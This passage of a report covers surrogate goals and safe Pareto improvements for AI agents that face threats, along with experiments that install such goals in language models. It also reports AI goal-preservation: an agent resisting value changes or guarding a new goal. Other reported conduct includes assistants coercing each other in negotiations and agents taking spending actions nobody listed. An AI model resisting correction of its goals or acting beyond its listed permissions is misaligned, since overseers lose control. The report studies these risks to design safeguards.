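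*Implementation lock-out* occurs when the parties would like to use a safe improvement but no longer can. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who sensibly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, in case it adopts harmful goals. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans.

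Such an exception would preserve the option, but the AI would have to decide on its own whether a change of values was really a surrogate goal and whether the humans were unreachable. The order matters here too if the agent cares about keeping its goals, as Baumann proposes. If Bob installs the surrogate goal first, this concern protects it, but if he first makes the agent attached to its existing goals, the agent will resist the surrogate goal.

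## Building a surrogate goal into a language model and testing it

To give a language model a surrogate goal, Bob has to change how it responds to text, because it has no table of payoffs in which he could enter a new value for burned money. Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on this, aiming to make models treat surrogate and default threats alike.

### Four ways to install the goal

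The simplest method is to explain surrogate goals in a prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each task, and to instruct the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of their own money like $1,000 spent on harming the user. The prompt also includes short texts, each labeled as a surrogate threat, such as "Give me the keys, or I'll burn all my money!", or as not a surrogate threat, such as an accidental fire in an envelope of cash.

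The prompt doesn't include examples of finished decisions because the right decision depends on the model. A model that would give in to a default threat a quarter of the time should also give in to the matching surrogate threat a quarter of the time, and a single example can't show that rate.

The second method is *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. Ideally, the researchers would have measured how likely the model was to give in to each default threat, then trained it to be equally likely to give in to the surrogate threat. But OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only example texts, not probabilities, so they collected answers to default threats and trained the model to give the same answers to surrogate threats. In the ScamCo scenario, for instance, the model would learn to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about damaging rumours. The training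 also included default threats, to keep the model's answers to them the same, and pointless threats, which it was supposed to ignore.

The third method has three steps, each in a separate conversation with a model:

1. *Detection.* The model decides whether the text contains a threat by somebody to burn their own money.
2. *Translation.* If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the person makes the threat they would otherwise have made, at the same cost, and leaves everything else alone.
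3. *Response.* The model reads the rewritten text and decides whether to give in. If the first step found no surrogate threat, it reads the original text instead.

In one example in the translation prompt, a bestselling author will burn $500,000 unless the publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. In the translated version, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000.

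The fourth method uses the same three steps but fine-tunes a model to do the translation. The researchers trained it on 71 pairs of threats and kept 30 for testing.

### Why the responding model must not know

A model could carry out all three steps in one conversation. The researchers separated them because what a model has read can affect what it writes next. After reading about surrogate goals, it might start to reason in game-theoretic terms. It might also realise that the bonfire would do the user no harm, and give in less often. When the conversations are separate, the model that decides David's case sees only a threat to spread rumours. If detection and translation work perfectly, it has to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

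This procedure also avoids some of the dangers of giving an agent a new goal. The responding model doesn't mind burned money, so it has no reason to seek a court order against destroying banknotes or to delete the surrogate goal. Unlike an agent with Baumann's dormant goal, it never comes to care about the surrogate.

The translator, however, must infer what the threatener would otherwise have done. This is easy in the ScamCo scenario, because the cost of spreading rumours appears in the text before anybody makes a threat. But Bob's agent might receive only a message that Alice will burn $100 unless he leaves the market. If the translator infers the $1,000 rumour campaign, the agent refuses when it estimates the chance that Alice will follow through at below 30%, as before. If the translator instead infers a nuisance lawsuit that would cost Bob $400, the agent refuses when its estimate is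 below 75%. Bob no longer has to specify in advance how much each threat to burn money should matter, but he relies on the translator to identify Alice's options correctly.

### The scenarios and the measurements

The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then reviewed each one twice by hand and corrected most of them. Every scenario has a default threat, a matching surrogate threat and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The pointless threat shows whether a model has adopted the intended surrogate goal or gives in to anyone who makes a demand.

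In preliminary trials, even strong models without a surrogate goal often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to default ones. The researchers suspect that truly pointless threats are rare in the text models learn from. For example, someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless they are paid $100 probably has reason to think the target would mind. Some other models seemed never to give in to any threat, so a surrogate goal would have been trivial to implement in them.

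The researchers therefore wrote a longer default prompt with instructions to ignore harmless threats and give in to highly effective ones. The default behaviour in the study thus depends partly on those instructions, and a model without them might behave quite differently.

The default prompt may also have put the simple surrogate prompt at a disadvantage. The default prompt lists threats to waste resources on useless actions among the threats to ignore, and this closely resembles a threat to burn banknotes. The surrogate prompt is written to take precedence, but the model still has to reconcile the two. The three-step procedure doesn't give the responding model these conflicting instructions.

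The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat. Let *p* be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to a default threat, and *q* the probability that the modified model gives in to the matching surrogate threat. The main measure of success is the average of (*q* − *p*)² over all scenarios, which is ideally zero.

Squaring the observed difference would exaggerate the gap. Suppose a model gives in to both threats exactly half the time. With 20 answers to each, the squared difference would average 0.025 by chance alone, which looks like a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtract an estimate of this chance variation. If *a* and *b* are the observed shares of answers that give in to the two threats, and *n* is the number of answers to each, the corrected estimate is

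(*a* − *b*)² − *a*(1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1) − *b*(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1).

For a model that gives in to one threat 12 times out of 20 and to the other 8 times, this is about 0.015. With 11 and 9, it is about −0.016. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate can be when the observed difference is smaller than chance alone would usually produce.

To look for side effects, the researchers used 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 266 of them, somebody intends to burn the money, often as performance art. In the other 950, it might burn by accident. The researchers measured how much each method changed the model's probability of choosing the action that would save the money. They also gave the models standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness, and asked the models whether they agreed with statements about topics such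 as ambition and obedience to authority.

### What the experiments found

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure both worked much better than the simple prompt:

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and default threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn but nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
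| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

The ranking in the middle column was the same for all the language models tested, although the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. A mean squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure left responses to default threats almost unchanged and did not make models give in more to pointless threats. The simple prompt changed responses to default threats considerably, and its effect on pointless threats varied by model.

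GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, so the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. It possibly refused because the translator has to write a realistic threat, which a cautious model may take for a harmful request. If GPT-3.5 refused mainly in the nastier cases, the remaining 55 are not representative. A deployed agent would also need a fallback for when its translator refuses. If the agent passed on the original text, the responding model would ignore the bonfire.

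Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from GPT-4, a more capable model. This makes sense because a surrogate goal should preserve how the agent already responds to threats rather than improve it.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had at most a very small effect on the standard test scores. The simple prompt lowered scores more, but unpredictably. Claude 3 Opus scored much worse with it, apparently because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 scored no worse. However, GPT-4 refused far more often to say whether it agreed with the statements about ambition and similar topics.

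Those statements provide only weak evidence about the models' values. The researchers drew 2,200 of them, but only 197 got a valid answer from every combination of model and method. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts and none were about wanting to acquire wealth, which would have been especially relevant to a goal about money.

The researchers conclude that the three-step procedure is the best of the four because it has the fewest side effects. Bob would probably agree if his agent mostly did ordinary business and rarely received threats. However, the 9-point change under fine-tuning comes from scenarios that all involve burning money, so a fine-tuned agent would not necessarily behave differently in 9% of Bob's everyday affairs.

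### What a small average can hide

A mean squared difference of 0.001 over 101 scenarios could come from a gap of about 3 points in every scenario, or from a perfect match in 100 scenarios and a gap of 32 points in the other one. The second case is much more dangerous for Bob, because a threatener who discovers that scenario can use it every time.

Squaring also removes the direction of the gap, which a designer needs to know. With the figures used earlier, Alice ends up $400 better off if the agent gives in than if it refuses, so each percentage point is worth $4 to her per threat on average. If the agent gives in to burning 3 points less often than to advertising, she loses $12 per threat by switching to burning, and she will stay with the advertising threat if the two cost her the same. If it gives in to burning 32 points more often, she gains $128 per threat by switching, which is a strong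 reason to threaten Bob more.

### Newer models and a live threatener

The study used models from the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024 and published the results two years later. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better, or they may identify a threat as harmless more quickly. Nobody appears to have published a test of surrogate goals on them.

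The study also had no live threatener. Each model read a finished story and chose whether to give in. The results show that a model can respond to the two kinds of threat in nearly the same way. They don't show whether Alice would notice this, believe it and switch to burning money, or what an agent would do if it could spend money, contact other people or negotiate.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against a live threatener in *Inter-Agent Influence*, though without a surrogate goal. In one experiment, two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one assistant to win its preferred slot by coercion and gave it tools for making the other side worse off. It won that slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users. The true failure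 rate may be somewhat lower, because these negotiations were limited to eight turns and the others to twelve.

Threats against current models can therefore produce outcomes that both sides would rather avoid. A surrogate goal would not prevent all of these losses, since two assistants can fail to agree on a meeting even if nobody carries out a threat. The results also depended heavily on which models were paired, so a surrogate goal that holds up against one threatener might fail against another. Coercion improved the threatener's average result in nine of the 18 pairings and worsened it in seven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of the failed negotiations.

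### Testing for conduct that rules out safe improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk is planning tests that do not depend on any particular surrogate goal. In the center's research agenda, DiGiovanni proposes looking for "SPI-incompatible" behaviour and reasoning, meaning anything that might needlessly rule out a safe Pareto improvement. The agenda lists several kinds of failure. The examples here are constructed, and the first two use Erin and Frank's meeting:

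| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Making or recommending an incompatible commitment | Frank asks for a program that insists on Slot 2 whatever happens, and the model writes it without a word of warning. |
| Not suggesting an obvious improvement | The model expects both assistants to insist on different slots but never mentions Slot 3 as a fallback. |
| Misunderstanding the concept | The model calls a deal a safe Pareto improvement because it raises everybody's average payoff. |
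| Reasoning badly about it | The model rejects a surrogate goal because it thinks Alice would profit from burning her own money. |
| Overconfidence | The model says that experts agree on which promises Alice should require from Bob. |
| Not investigating | The model has a week and a search engine but commits Bob to refusing all threats without looking for alternatives. |

A model may have good reason to decline a safe improvement, as the bandits in the earlier story did when they kept their weapons. DiGiovanni therefore wants to focus on unambiguous mistakes, such as refusing because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives.

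The center plans to begin with conversations, then test negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then use more elaborate simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. It also wants to find out whether simple measures, such as giving a model reading material about safe Pareto improvements, lead to better behaviour. It would share the results with safety teams at AI companies.

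DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and is unsure how well findings from today's models will apply to future models. Attempts to correct the failures could also do harm. For example, a model that had learned to be wary of all commitments might delay adopting a surrogate goal until Alice had already committed to advertising.

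This work is still at an early stage. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow, some next steps and a rough idea of what should count as an unambiguous failure, and invites collaborators to join a private code repository. The center has not published failure rates. The agenda reports an informal impression that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, so Bob has a reason not to let his agent design its own surrogate goal yet.

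### A test procedure for a designer

Bob needs to test his own agent with the tools and permissions it will have when deployed. The following procedure, constructed for this report, combines the measurements in the 2026 study with tests for the failures described in earlier sections.

1. Write scenarios based on Bob's business and run the agent on them without the surrogate goal. If it always gives in, never gives in, or gives in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, correct that first, because otherwise the later comparisons will mean little.
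2. Install the surrogate goal and compare how often the agent gives in to each kind of threat. Record the direction of every gap and look at the worst scenarios as well as the average.
3. Try cases that merely resemble threats, such as the artist who burns banknotes in a performance and the wholesaler who would burn her unsold stock anyway. The agent should behave as it did before.
4. Let another AI system play Alice, and let it choose between advertising, burning money, doing both and leaving Bob alone. Vary what advertising costs her without telling Bob's agent. Record how often she chooses the surrogate, how much she extracts and what Bob really loses.
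5. Give the agent a budget, a way to send messages and the ability to hire other agents, and look for actions that Bob did not list.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change.

For the second step, 20 answers per threat are enough to estimate an average over many scenarios but far too few to rule out a problem in any single one. If the agent gives in about half the time, the margin of error on the difference between the two threats in one scenario is about 31 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 770 answers to each threat. Bob can save money by running all the scenarios 20 times, then repeating only those that look bad or matter most and using only the new answers for the final estimate.

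The fourth step needs several models in Alice's role, and some may be unwilling to play it. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of the 2,221 runs in which it was told to coerce the other side. If Bob used only such a model, he might conclude that his agent was safe even though nobody had seriously threatened it.

Bob can't write the trials for the fifth step alone, since he would include only actions he has already thought of. Someone who did not help write the instruction should add options to the simulation without telling him. That person might add a court that bans the burning of banknotes, a cheap way to repair Bob's reputation, or a contractor who never hears about the surrogate goal. They should also let Alice film her bonfire outside the shop. Bob then compares his real losses with and without the surrogate goal. If he recorded only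 whether the agent gave in, he would miss the $500 the agent spent on a court order.

Some trials should be open-ended, with no planted options, so that the agent can come up with actions that neither Bob nor his helper expected. Bob can use the results to estimate the chance that the next run will produce a kind of action he has not seen before. Suppose he records the main action in each of 200 runs and finds 12 kinds that each occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, puts the chance of a new kind at about 12 in 200, or 6%. If that is too high, he can run more trials or take away some of the agent's tools.

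The estimate applies only to runs under the same conditions, and it does not measure how much harm an unseen action would do. In the sabotage case, for example, the commissions would not have used saboteurs in any number of trials that allowed armies. The parliaments would have had to enforce the ban on armies during the trials and use commissions at least as resourceful as the ones they meant to send.

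## Verification and contracts that leave less to foresight

Bob can test how his agent responds to threats, but Alice also has to believe the results. People usually judge what someone cares about by watching what they do. If Bob's agent spends money every week on keeping his customers happy, Alice can infer that it cares about his reputation. But the agent should never spend anything on its surrogate goal of preventing bonfires, because that goal is worthless to Bob. If Bob designs the goal well, Alice will therefore see little evidence that his agent has it. Baumann concluded that a surrogate goal cannot be both credible and free of side effects if conduct is the main evidence of an agent's values.

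### Displays and discounts

Baumann suggested that an agent might spend a little on the surrogate goal to make it credible. For example, Bob's agent could pay for posters asking people not to burn banknotes. This costs money and may not convince Alice. Suppose, as before, that the agent gives in to 80% of threats and Alice carries out half of those it refuses. If she believes in the surrogate goal, Bob's average loss per threat falls from $340 to $240, so an honest Bob would pay up to $100 per threat to be believed. A dishonest Bob, whose agent secretly refuses every threat to burn money, would lose nothing if she believed him, so he would pay up to $340, which is enough for any display an honest Bob would pay for.

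A record of past threats is better evidence. An agent that gives in 80% of the time will refuse three threats in a row less than 1% of the time, so Alice would soon notice a fraud. But Bob can build such a record only by receiving threats and giving in to most of them.

He could also compensate Alice for her doubts with the discount described earlier, which makes the surrogate threat cheaper for her to carry out, but the discount would have to be large. Suppose Alice binds herself to her threats, and the agent gives in to half of them if the surrogate goal is real. She makes $100 on average by threatening a $100 campaign. If she is 90% sure that the goal is real, she will switch to burning money only if burning about $64 affects the agent as much as the campaign does. If she is 80% sure, burning about $33 must have that effect. If she is only two-thirds sure, no discount is enough, because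 even a free bonfire would earn her no more than the campaign.

### What Alice could inspect

Baumann hoped that developers could build advanced AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone, but current methods fall well short of this. Alice could ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but no method can yet reliably tell from them what a model will protect and how strongly. She can learn more by testing the model. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a surrogate goal has to be credible to work, but their experiments measure only how models respond. Such tests can show that a particular model gave in to both kinds of threat at about the same rate in a particular set of stories, but not that it will do the same when the threat is real, or that Bob will deploy the model he let her test.

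Alice only needs to know what the model will do if she threatens to burn money, not what its goals are. The three-step procedure described earlier makes this easier to check, because the responding model has no surrogate goal to look for. Alice could read the prompts and the code that connects the steps to confirm that every threat to burn money goes through the translator before it reaches the responding model. She would still have to test how accurately the first two steps work and make sure that Bob runs the same software afterwards.

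Baumann also suggests that a threatener could run a faithful simulation of the target. This would answer Alice's question directly, but it would also let her try many different wordings of a threat. If she found one to which the agent gives in 95% of the time, Bob's average loss from a threat to burn money would rise from $240 to $285. Bob would be safer if an independent auditor ran the tests and told Alice only whether the two rates match.

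A court can enforce a public contract only if it can observe whether the parties kept it. Suppose Bob promises that his agent will mind the burning. If the agent then refuses a threat of burning, nobody can prove that Bob broke his promise, because the agent sometimes refuses default threats too. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (AAAI 2026) therefore looks for safe Pareto improvements that need only *ex post verifiable* commitments, which the other side or an outsider can check by watching what happens. The paper argues that almost any kind of outside enforcement depends on being able to check commitments this way. It also considers transparency about goals unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own heads.

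### Promising not to do something

The simplest promise of this kind is a *disarmament*, a commitment not to take certain actions. In the paper's example, a lawyer and a customer negotiate a contract, and each makes a high, medium or low demand. The lawyer can hide loopholes in the fine print, and does so by default because this always benefits her. The customer therefore insists on a simple contract, which limits the damage but is less flexible. If the lawyer publicly promises their mutual friends that she will not use loopholes, the customer can accept a complicated contract. They then bargain over the same demands as before, but each receives a payoff exactly 1 higher than without the promise, whatever they demand.

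An observer can check the promise just by reading the contract. The argument has a small flaw in the published payoff table, where the customer is indifferent between a simple and a complicated contract once the loopholes are gone. The safety argument works only if he does at least slightly worse with the simple contract, as he does in the story.

Disarmaments that are safe improvements are hard to find. The paper proves that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, even if there are two players and only one of them disarms. Checking a proposed disarmament is as hard as *graph isomorphism*, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Researchers believe that this problem has no fast general solution but is easier than NP-complete problems.

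A disarmament is also a list of forbidden actions, so it has the same weakness as the ban on armies in the sabotage case. An observer can confirm that nobody raised an army, but this does not protect against sabotage.

### Token games

In a *token game*, the players' announcements determine what they have to do. The paper's example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Each can claim the whole seaway, including the part inside the other's territory, or only the disputed part, and can assert the claim with its navy or by a diplomatic announcement. By default neither claims the whole seaway, because a country that did so alone would face international outrage and receive a payoff of −10.

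If both countries did claim everything, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the first would get 8 and the second −1. This total of 7 is higher than any they can reach by default. The token game makes use of it. Each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a slip of paper, they reveal the slips together, and a public lottery selects what they do:

| Slips | Payoffs by default | Average payoffs under the agreement | What the countries do |
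|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20%: both announce a claim to the disputed part. 80%: both claim everything, and a coin toss decides which one uses its navy |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim everything. The first uses its navy with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/3 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50%: both announce a claim to the disputed part. 50%: both send their navies there |

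Each payoff *v* has become 0.6*v* + 2, so the game with slips is isomorphic to the one the countries would have played by default. Neither country does worse in any row. No fixed plan could satisfy two countries that each expect 5, because none gives both of them more than 3.5.

An observer has to check that each country chose before seeing the other's slip, that the lottery was fair, and that each country did what the lottery selected. Nobody has to examine the countries' goals or their reasons for what they wrote. The countries do not need agents either, since they can fill in the slips themselves.

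The agreement works only if it is enforced. If both slips say "navy" and the lottery then orders a naval battle, both countries would rather call it off. If they expect to call it off, two "navy" slips are worth 2 to each of them instead of −4. Writing "navy" is then never worse than writing "announcement", so both countries write it. A country that would have won the disputed part by default gets 2 instead of 5.

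A computer can quickly decide whether a game has a safe improvement of this kind. With two players, one always exists if every payoff pair that could occur by default can be improved for one player without making the other worse off. None exists if two or more different pairs cannot be improved this way. The desert dispute falls into the second group. When at least one country refrains, the two payoffs add up to 2, the highest total in the game, so these payoffs have to stay as they are. A change of scale that keeps two of a country's payoffs the same keeps all of them the same, including the −3 for war. The parliaments' original instruction can replace war with a clash of leaders because it gives the commissions a false value for the clash, whereas players in a token game respond to their real payoffs.

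The paper also considers token games without lotteries, in which each pair of announcements leads to one pair of actions. These games guarantee players their payoffs rather than only an average, but fewer payoffs are available.

### Acting on a revealed default

The third kind of commitment applies when a player can prove what they would have done by default. The player promises to take the action that a published list assigns to that default choice. In the earlier example of two robots that share a resource, the first player could promise, "If my robot would have stolen and worked on Project 1, it will work honestly on Project 1", and likewise for Project 2. An observer checks the promise by comparing the revealed choice and the robot's conduct with the list.

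Few people can prove what they would have done by default. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* gives the example of someone who was always going to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. If all the players can reveal their defaults and commit jointly, a safe improvement exists whenever some possible default outcome is wasteful, and it is easy to find because the players can agree to replace that outcome with a better one. If only one player can reveal its default and commit, deciding whether a safe improvement exists is NP-hard.

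The two parliaments could use this method if each had a sealed plan for the desert that its commission had written before anyone suggested changing the result. If both plans said to demand the desert, the parliaments would send leaders instead of armies. If the commissions knew about this replacement in advance, both would demand the desert, because demanding would no longer risk war. A country that would otherwise have won the desert might then have to settle for 1.

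The same idea suggests a checkable version of Bob's surrogate goal, though this is an inference and nobody appears to have tried it. Bob deposits the three-step software with a notary and posts a bond. If Alice threatens to burn money, the notary runs the software on her message, and Bob has to do what it decides. He could save $300 by refusing when the software gives in, so the bond has to be larger than that. Alice then doesn't have to guess whether Bob's agent minds the burning, but he could still have deposited an unusually stubborn agent, a problem the lawyer's contract in an earlier section addresses.

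### Burning, payments and outside bettors

In a follow-up paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld extended token games by letting the players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other or trade with an outsider.

Destroying payoff can keep the new game isomorphic to the old one. In one example, the agreement has to raise the first player's payoff from 4 to 5 while leaving the second player's at 0. The players use an outcome that gives both 5, and the second player burns its 5, since otherwise the new game would have different incentives. In two-player games, if ordinary token games offer no safe improvement, adding burning can help only one of the players.

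Payments are more useful. The example is Chicken with Concede, in which the second player has an extra action that is always worse for them than swerving:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

By default nobody concedes, although conceding produces a total of 8 and no other outcome produces more than 6. Under the agreement, the players announce "dare" or "swerve", and the second player then usually concedes in return for a payment:

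| Announcements | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the agreement | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, both swerve with probability 7/12 |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays 5 |
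| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays 4 |

Each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. A payoff of −9 becomes −2, while the winner's payoff of 5 stays the same. In the randomized equilibrium, where each player dares one time in six, the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

With payments, a safe improvement can exist even if no action is dominated. Ordinary token games allow this only if one outcome is at least as good for everyone as every default result. A safe improvement with payments always exists if some outcome of the full game has a higher total payoff than every possible default outcome. Payments do not help in the desert dispute because the best default outcomes already have the highest possible total.

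The outside-investor scheme described earlier does help there. Both countries keep their armies at home whatever the commissions announce, then make payments that leave each with the payoff the announced moves would have given it. If both commissions announce a demand, each country pays the investor 4 and is left with −3, as it would be after a war. The investor receives 8 in this case and nothing otherwise. If the chance of this is one in 16, the right to the payment is worth 0.5, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.00. This equals the average under the original instruction, but nobody has to give a commission false values.

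Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside investor almost always makes a safe improvement possible. The exception is a game in which every possible default outcome has the same total payoff and no other outcome has a higher one. The investor takes an ordinary gamble, and only the investor has to estimate the odds. The players should not learn the price until they have played, because it would reveal what the investor expects them to do. If no investor is willing to estimate the odds, two separate groups of players can swap the rights to each other's payments.

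### How often these schemes help

The table below shows results from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 350,000 random games, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The last column covers only games in which the players disagreed about which improvement was best. It gives the average share of a player's greatest possible gain that the player still received under the other player's preferred improvement.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Average joint gain | Share of gain kept |
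|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single result | 7.5% | 0.044 | 14% |
| Changing the agents' goals | 6.4% | 0.042 | 46% |
| Changing the agents' goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 7% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 15% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 14% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 9% |

Token games with payments help in far more games than the other methods, but in 71% of those games they help only one player, and the other has little reason to sign. With payments, both players gain in about 13% of all games, compared with 8% for ordinary token games. These percentages come from randomly generated games, which differ from real disputes, so they are weak evidence of how often two firms or countries could use each method.

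### Simulated conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another arrangement, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would. If they fail to agree, they accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This is a form of the renegotiation described earlier.

Suppose two equally strong countries want territory worth 10, and a war would inflict losses of 3 on each. A real war is then worth 2 to each on average, and a simulated one is worth 5. Neither has to offer better terms than before, provided that it is as likely to lose the simulation as the war. The agreement still has to keep both sides as afraid of failed talks as they were, or they may bargain harder because failure would harm them less.

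The loser of the simulation still has its whole army. It can accept 0 or start a real war worth 2 on average, so it will break the agreement unless the penalty for doing so is greater than 2. Without such a penalty, it would keep the agreement only if its chance of winning a real war were below 30%. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue more generally in *Causes of War* that weak enforcement increases the risk of war because either side can exploit a peace treaty later.

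They also find that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. In the example, a country with a secret weapon that gives it a 90% chance of victory expects 6 from a real war and only 5 from a simulation that treats the two sides as equal. It will refuse the simulation unless the programmers include the weapon, but revealing it to them may help the other side prepare a defence.

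The simulation can therefore be wrong about any option its designers overlooked. But an unforeseen attack inside the simulation destroys nothing, while the saboteurs in the earlier example wrecked real pipelines. A more modest agreement needs less foresight. In one of the center's examples, two AIs negotiate over which values to give a successor, and one plans to trigger a doomsday device if the other refuses its demand for an 80% share. They agree to fight without doomsday devices if their demands conflict, which doesn't require anyone to calculate who would win.

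### Matching safeguards to failures

All of these arrangements still require an understanding of the real situation. A token game limits an agent to a few announcements, so a commission cannot announce "sabotage". But the principals still have to know the real payoffs, and someone has to make sure that each side carries out its prescribed acts, which can be the least familiar part of the arrangement. The seaway agreement gains its value from outcomes that would never occur by default, such as one country's navy occupying the whole passage while the other country merely protests. Neither government has experience of what a navy might do in that position.

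The investor scheme for the desert avoids this problem because both countries keep their armies at home, as they often do anyway. Under the payoffs in the sabotage case, a country that sent saboteurs against a defended neighbour would get −1 instead of 1. Sabotage therefore remains as pointless as it was by default, even though the parliaments have never thought of it. This suggests that a safe improvement is generally a better choice if it relies on familiar actions and settles the difference with money.

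Safeguards for the other failures are mostly inferences from the published work:

| What the principal overlooked | Possible safeguard | Status | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action that disarming makes attractive | Prescribe familiar acts and settle in money | Inference from a published scheme | Payments as painful as the conflict, and an investor |
| A better option that the instruction excludes | Return to the default instruction if somebody finds one | Inference | Somebody has to report it in time |
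| The agent's spending on the surrogate goal | Use a responding model that has no surrogate goal | Published and tested on language models | Errors in detecting and translating threats |
| A threat that hits both targets | Count only the larger of the two losses | Inference | The agent has to recognise the overlap |
| A reply with no counterpart | Limit the surrogate goal to threats with matching replies | Inference | No protection against other threats |
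| A contractor whom the instruction does not bind | Hold the principal responsible for the result | Inference | Monitoring, and a large enough penalty |
| The threatener's real costs | Let the agent choose the surrogate | Published, untested | The threatener has to be able to identify it |

Counting only the larger loss would help with the film of Alice burning money outside Bob's shop. The agent would treat the film as a $1,000 loss instead of $2,000, and would again refuse if it thought she was less than 30% likely to post it. If she was 20% likely to post it, Bob would lose $200 on average instead of $300, and $200 is what he would lose without a surrogate goal. The rule would also discourage Alice from combining threats. Burning $100 and spending another $100 on advertisements would count as a $1,000 loss, while burning $200 would count as $2,000.

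A narrow scope is the easiest safeguard to write. Bob could limit the surrogate goal to threats from rival firms that are below a certain sum and that his agent can only give in to or refuse. If half of the threats he receives fall outside these limits, he keeps about half of the benefit, which with the cautious agent means $50 per threat instead of $100. He also has to publish the limits, because Alice needs to know which threats the agent will take seriously.

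Holding principals responsible for results deals with the hired militia better than a longer instruction would. If Aliceland promises that no armed force will enter the desert on its behalf, an observer does not have to work out who gave orders to whom. The penalty has to account for undetected violations, so if observers would catch only half of all violations, it has to be at least twice what Aliceland could gain from one.

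### Returning to the default instruction

The parliaments could add a clause that cancels the new instruction as soon as anyone finds an action not on their list. The commissions would then play the original game as well as they could. This works well in the joint-venture case because both commissions want to report the oil company's offer. It would give each country 4, instead of an average of 1 under the permitted list.

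The clause works badly for sabotage. A commission that believes it alone has thought of saboteurs expects to gain by keeping quiet, and the other side may learn of them only when its pipelines explode. By then, cancelling the instruction does not repair the pipelines, and raising an army takes time. The clause therefore protects principals from missing an opportunity that both sides want to share, but does little against a weapon that only one side has noticed.

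It also gives a losing side an excuse to cancel. Suppose the commissions have announced their moves and Bobbesia is about to get 0. If Bobbesia can return to the original game by claiming to have discovered a new action, it can expect 0.75, which leaves Aliceland worse off. The agreement should therefore allow cancellation only before anyone reveals an announcement, or let a neutral party decide whether the discovery is genuine.

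Bob's version has a similar deadline. He can suspend the surrogate goal before Alice chooses a threat, and then she goes back to advertising and he loses only the benefit. If he suspends it after she has committed to burning money, he breaks a promise she relied on, and she will not trust his next surrogate goal.

### Letting the agent choose the surrogate

Bob's agent may know about Alice's share in the advertising firm, the law on destroying banknotes and many other things he has overlooked. It could use this knowledge if Bob gave it an *indirect* surrogate goal, defined as whatever surrogate goal he would have chosen if he could work out the details. Baumann modelled this on indirect descriptions of ethical goals, such as "what I would care about after a century of reflection".

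Alice may still be unable to identify the goal. Baumann speculated that the ideal surrogate might offset this uncertainty by being easier to threaten in other ways, but this would help only if Alice could eventually work out what the surrogate was.

A practical compromise, again an inference, is for the agent to choose the surrogate and publish it before anyone makes a threat. Bob could first list things he is sure he does not mind losing, and the agent could then choose from the list and set the weight. This uses the agent's knowledge of Alice's costs without letting it choose the old photographs in the back of the shop. The agent should choose before it has any surrogate goal, because afterwards it would want to protect that goal as well as Bob's interests.

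The compromise leaves Bob responsible for the list, and he can still misjudge what is harmless to him. It also doesn't help convince Alice that the agent will keep its commitment, so Bob would still need an auditor, a notary or a long record of threats.
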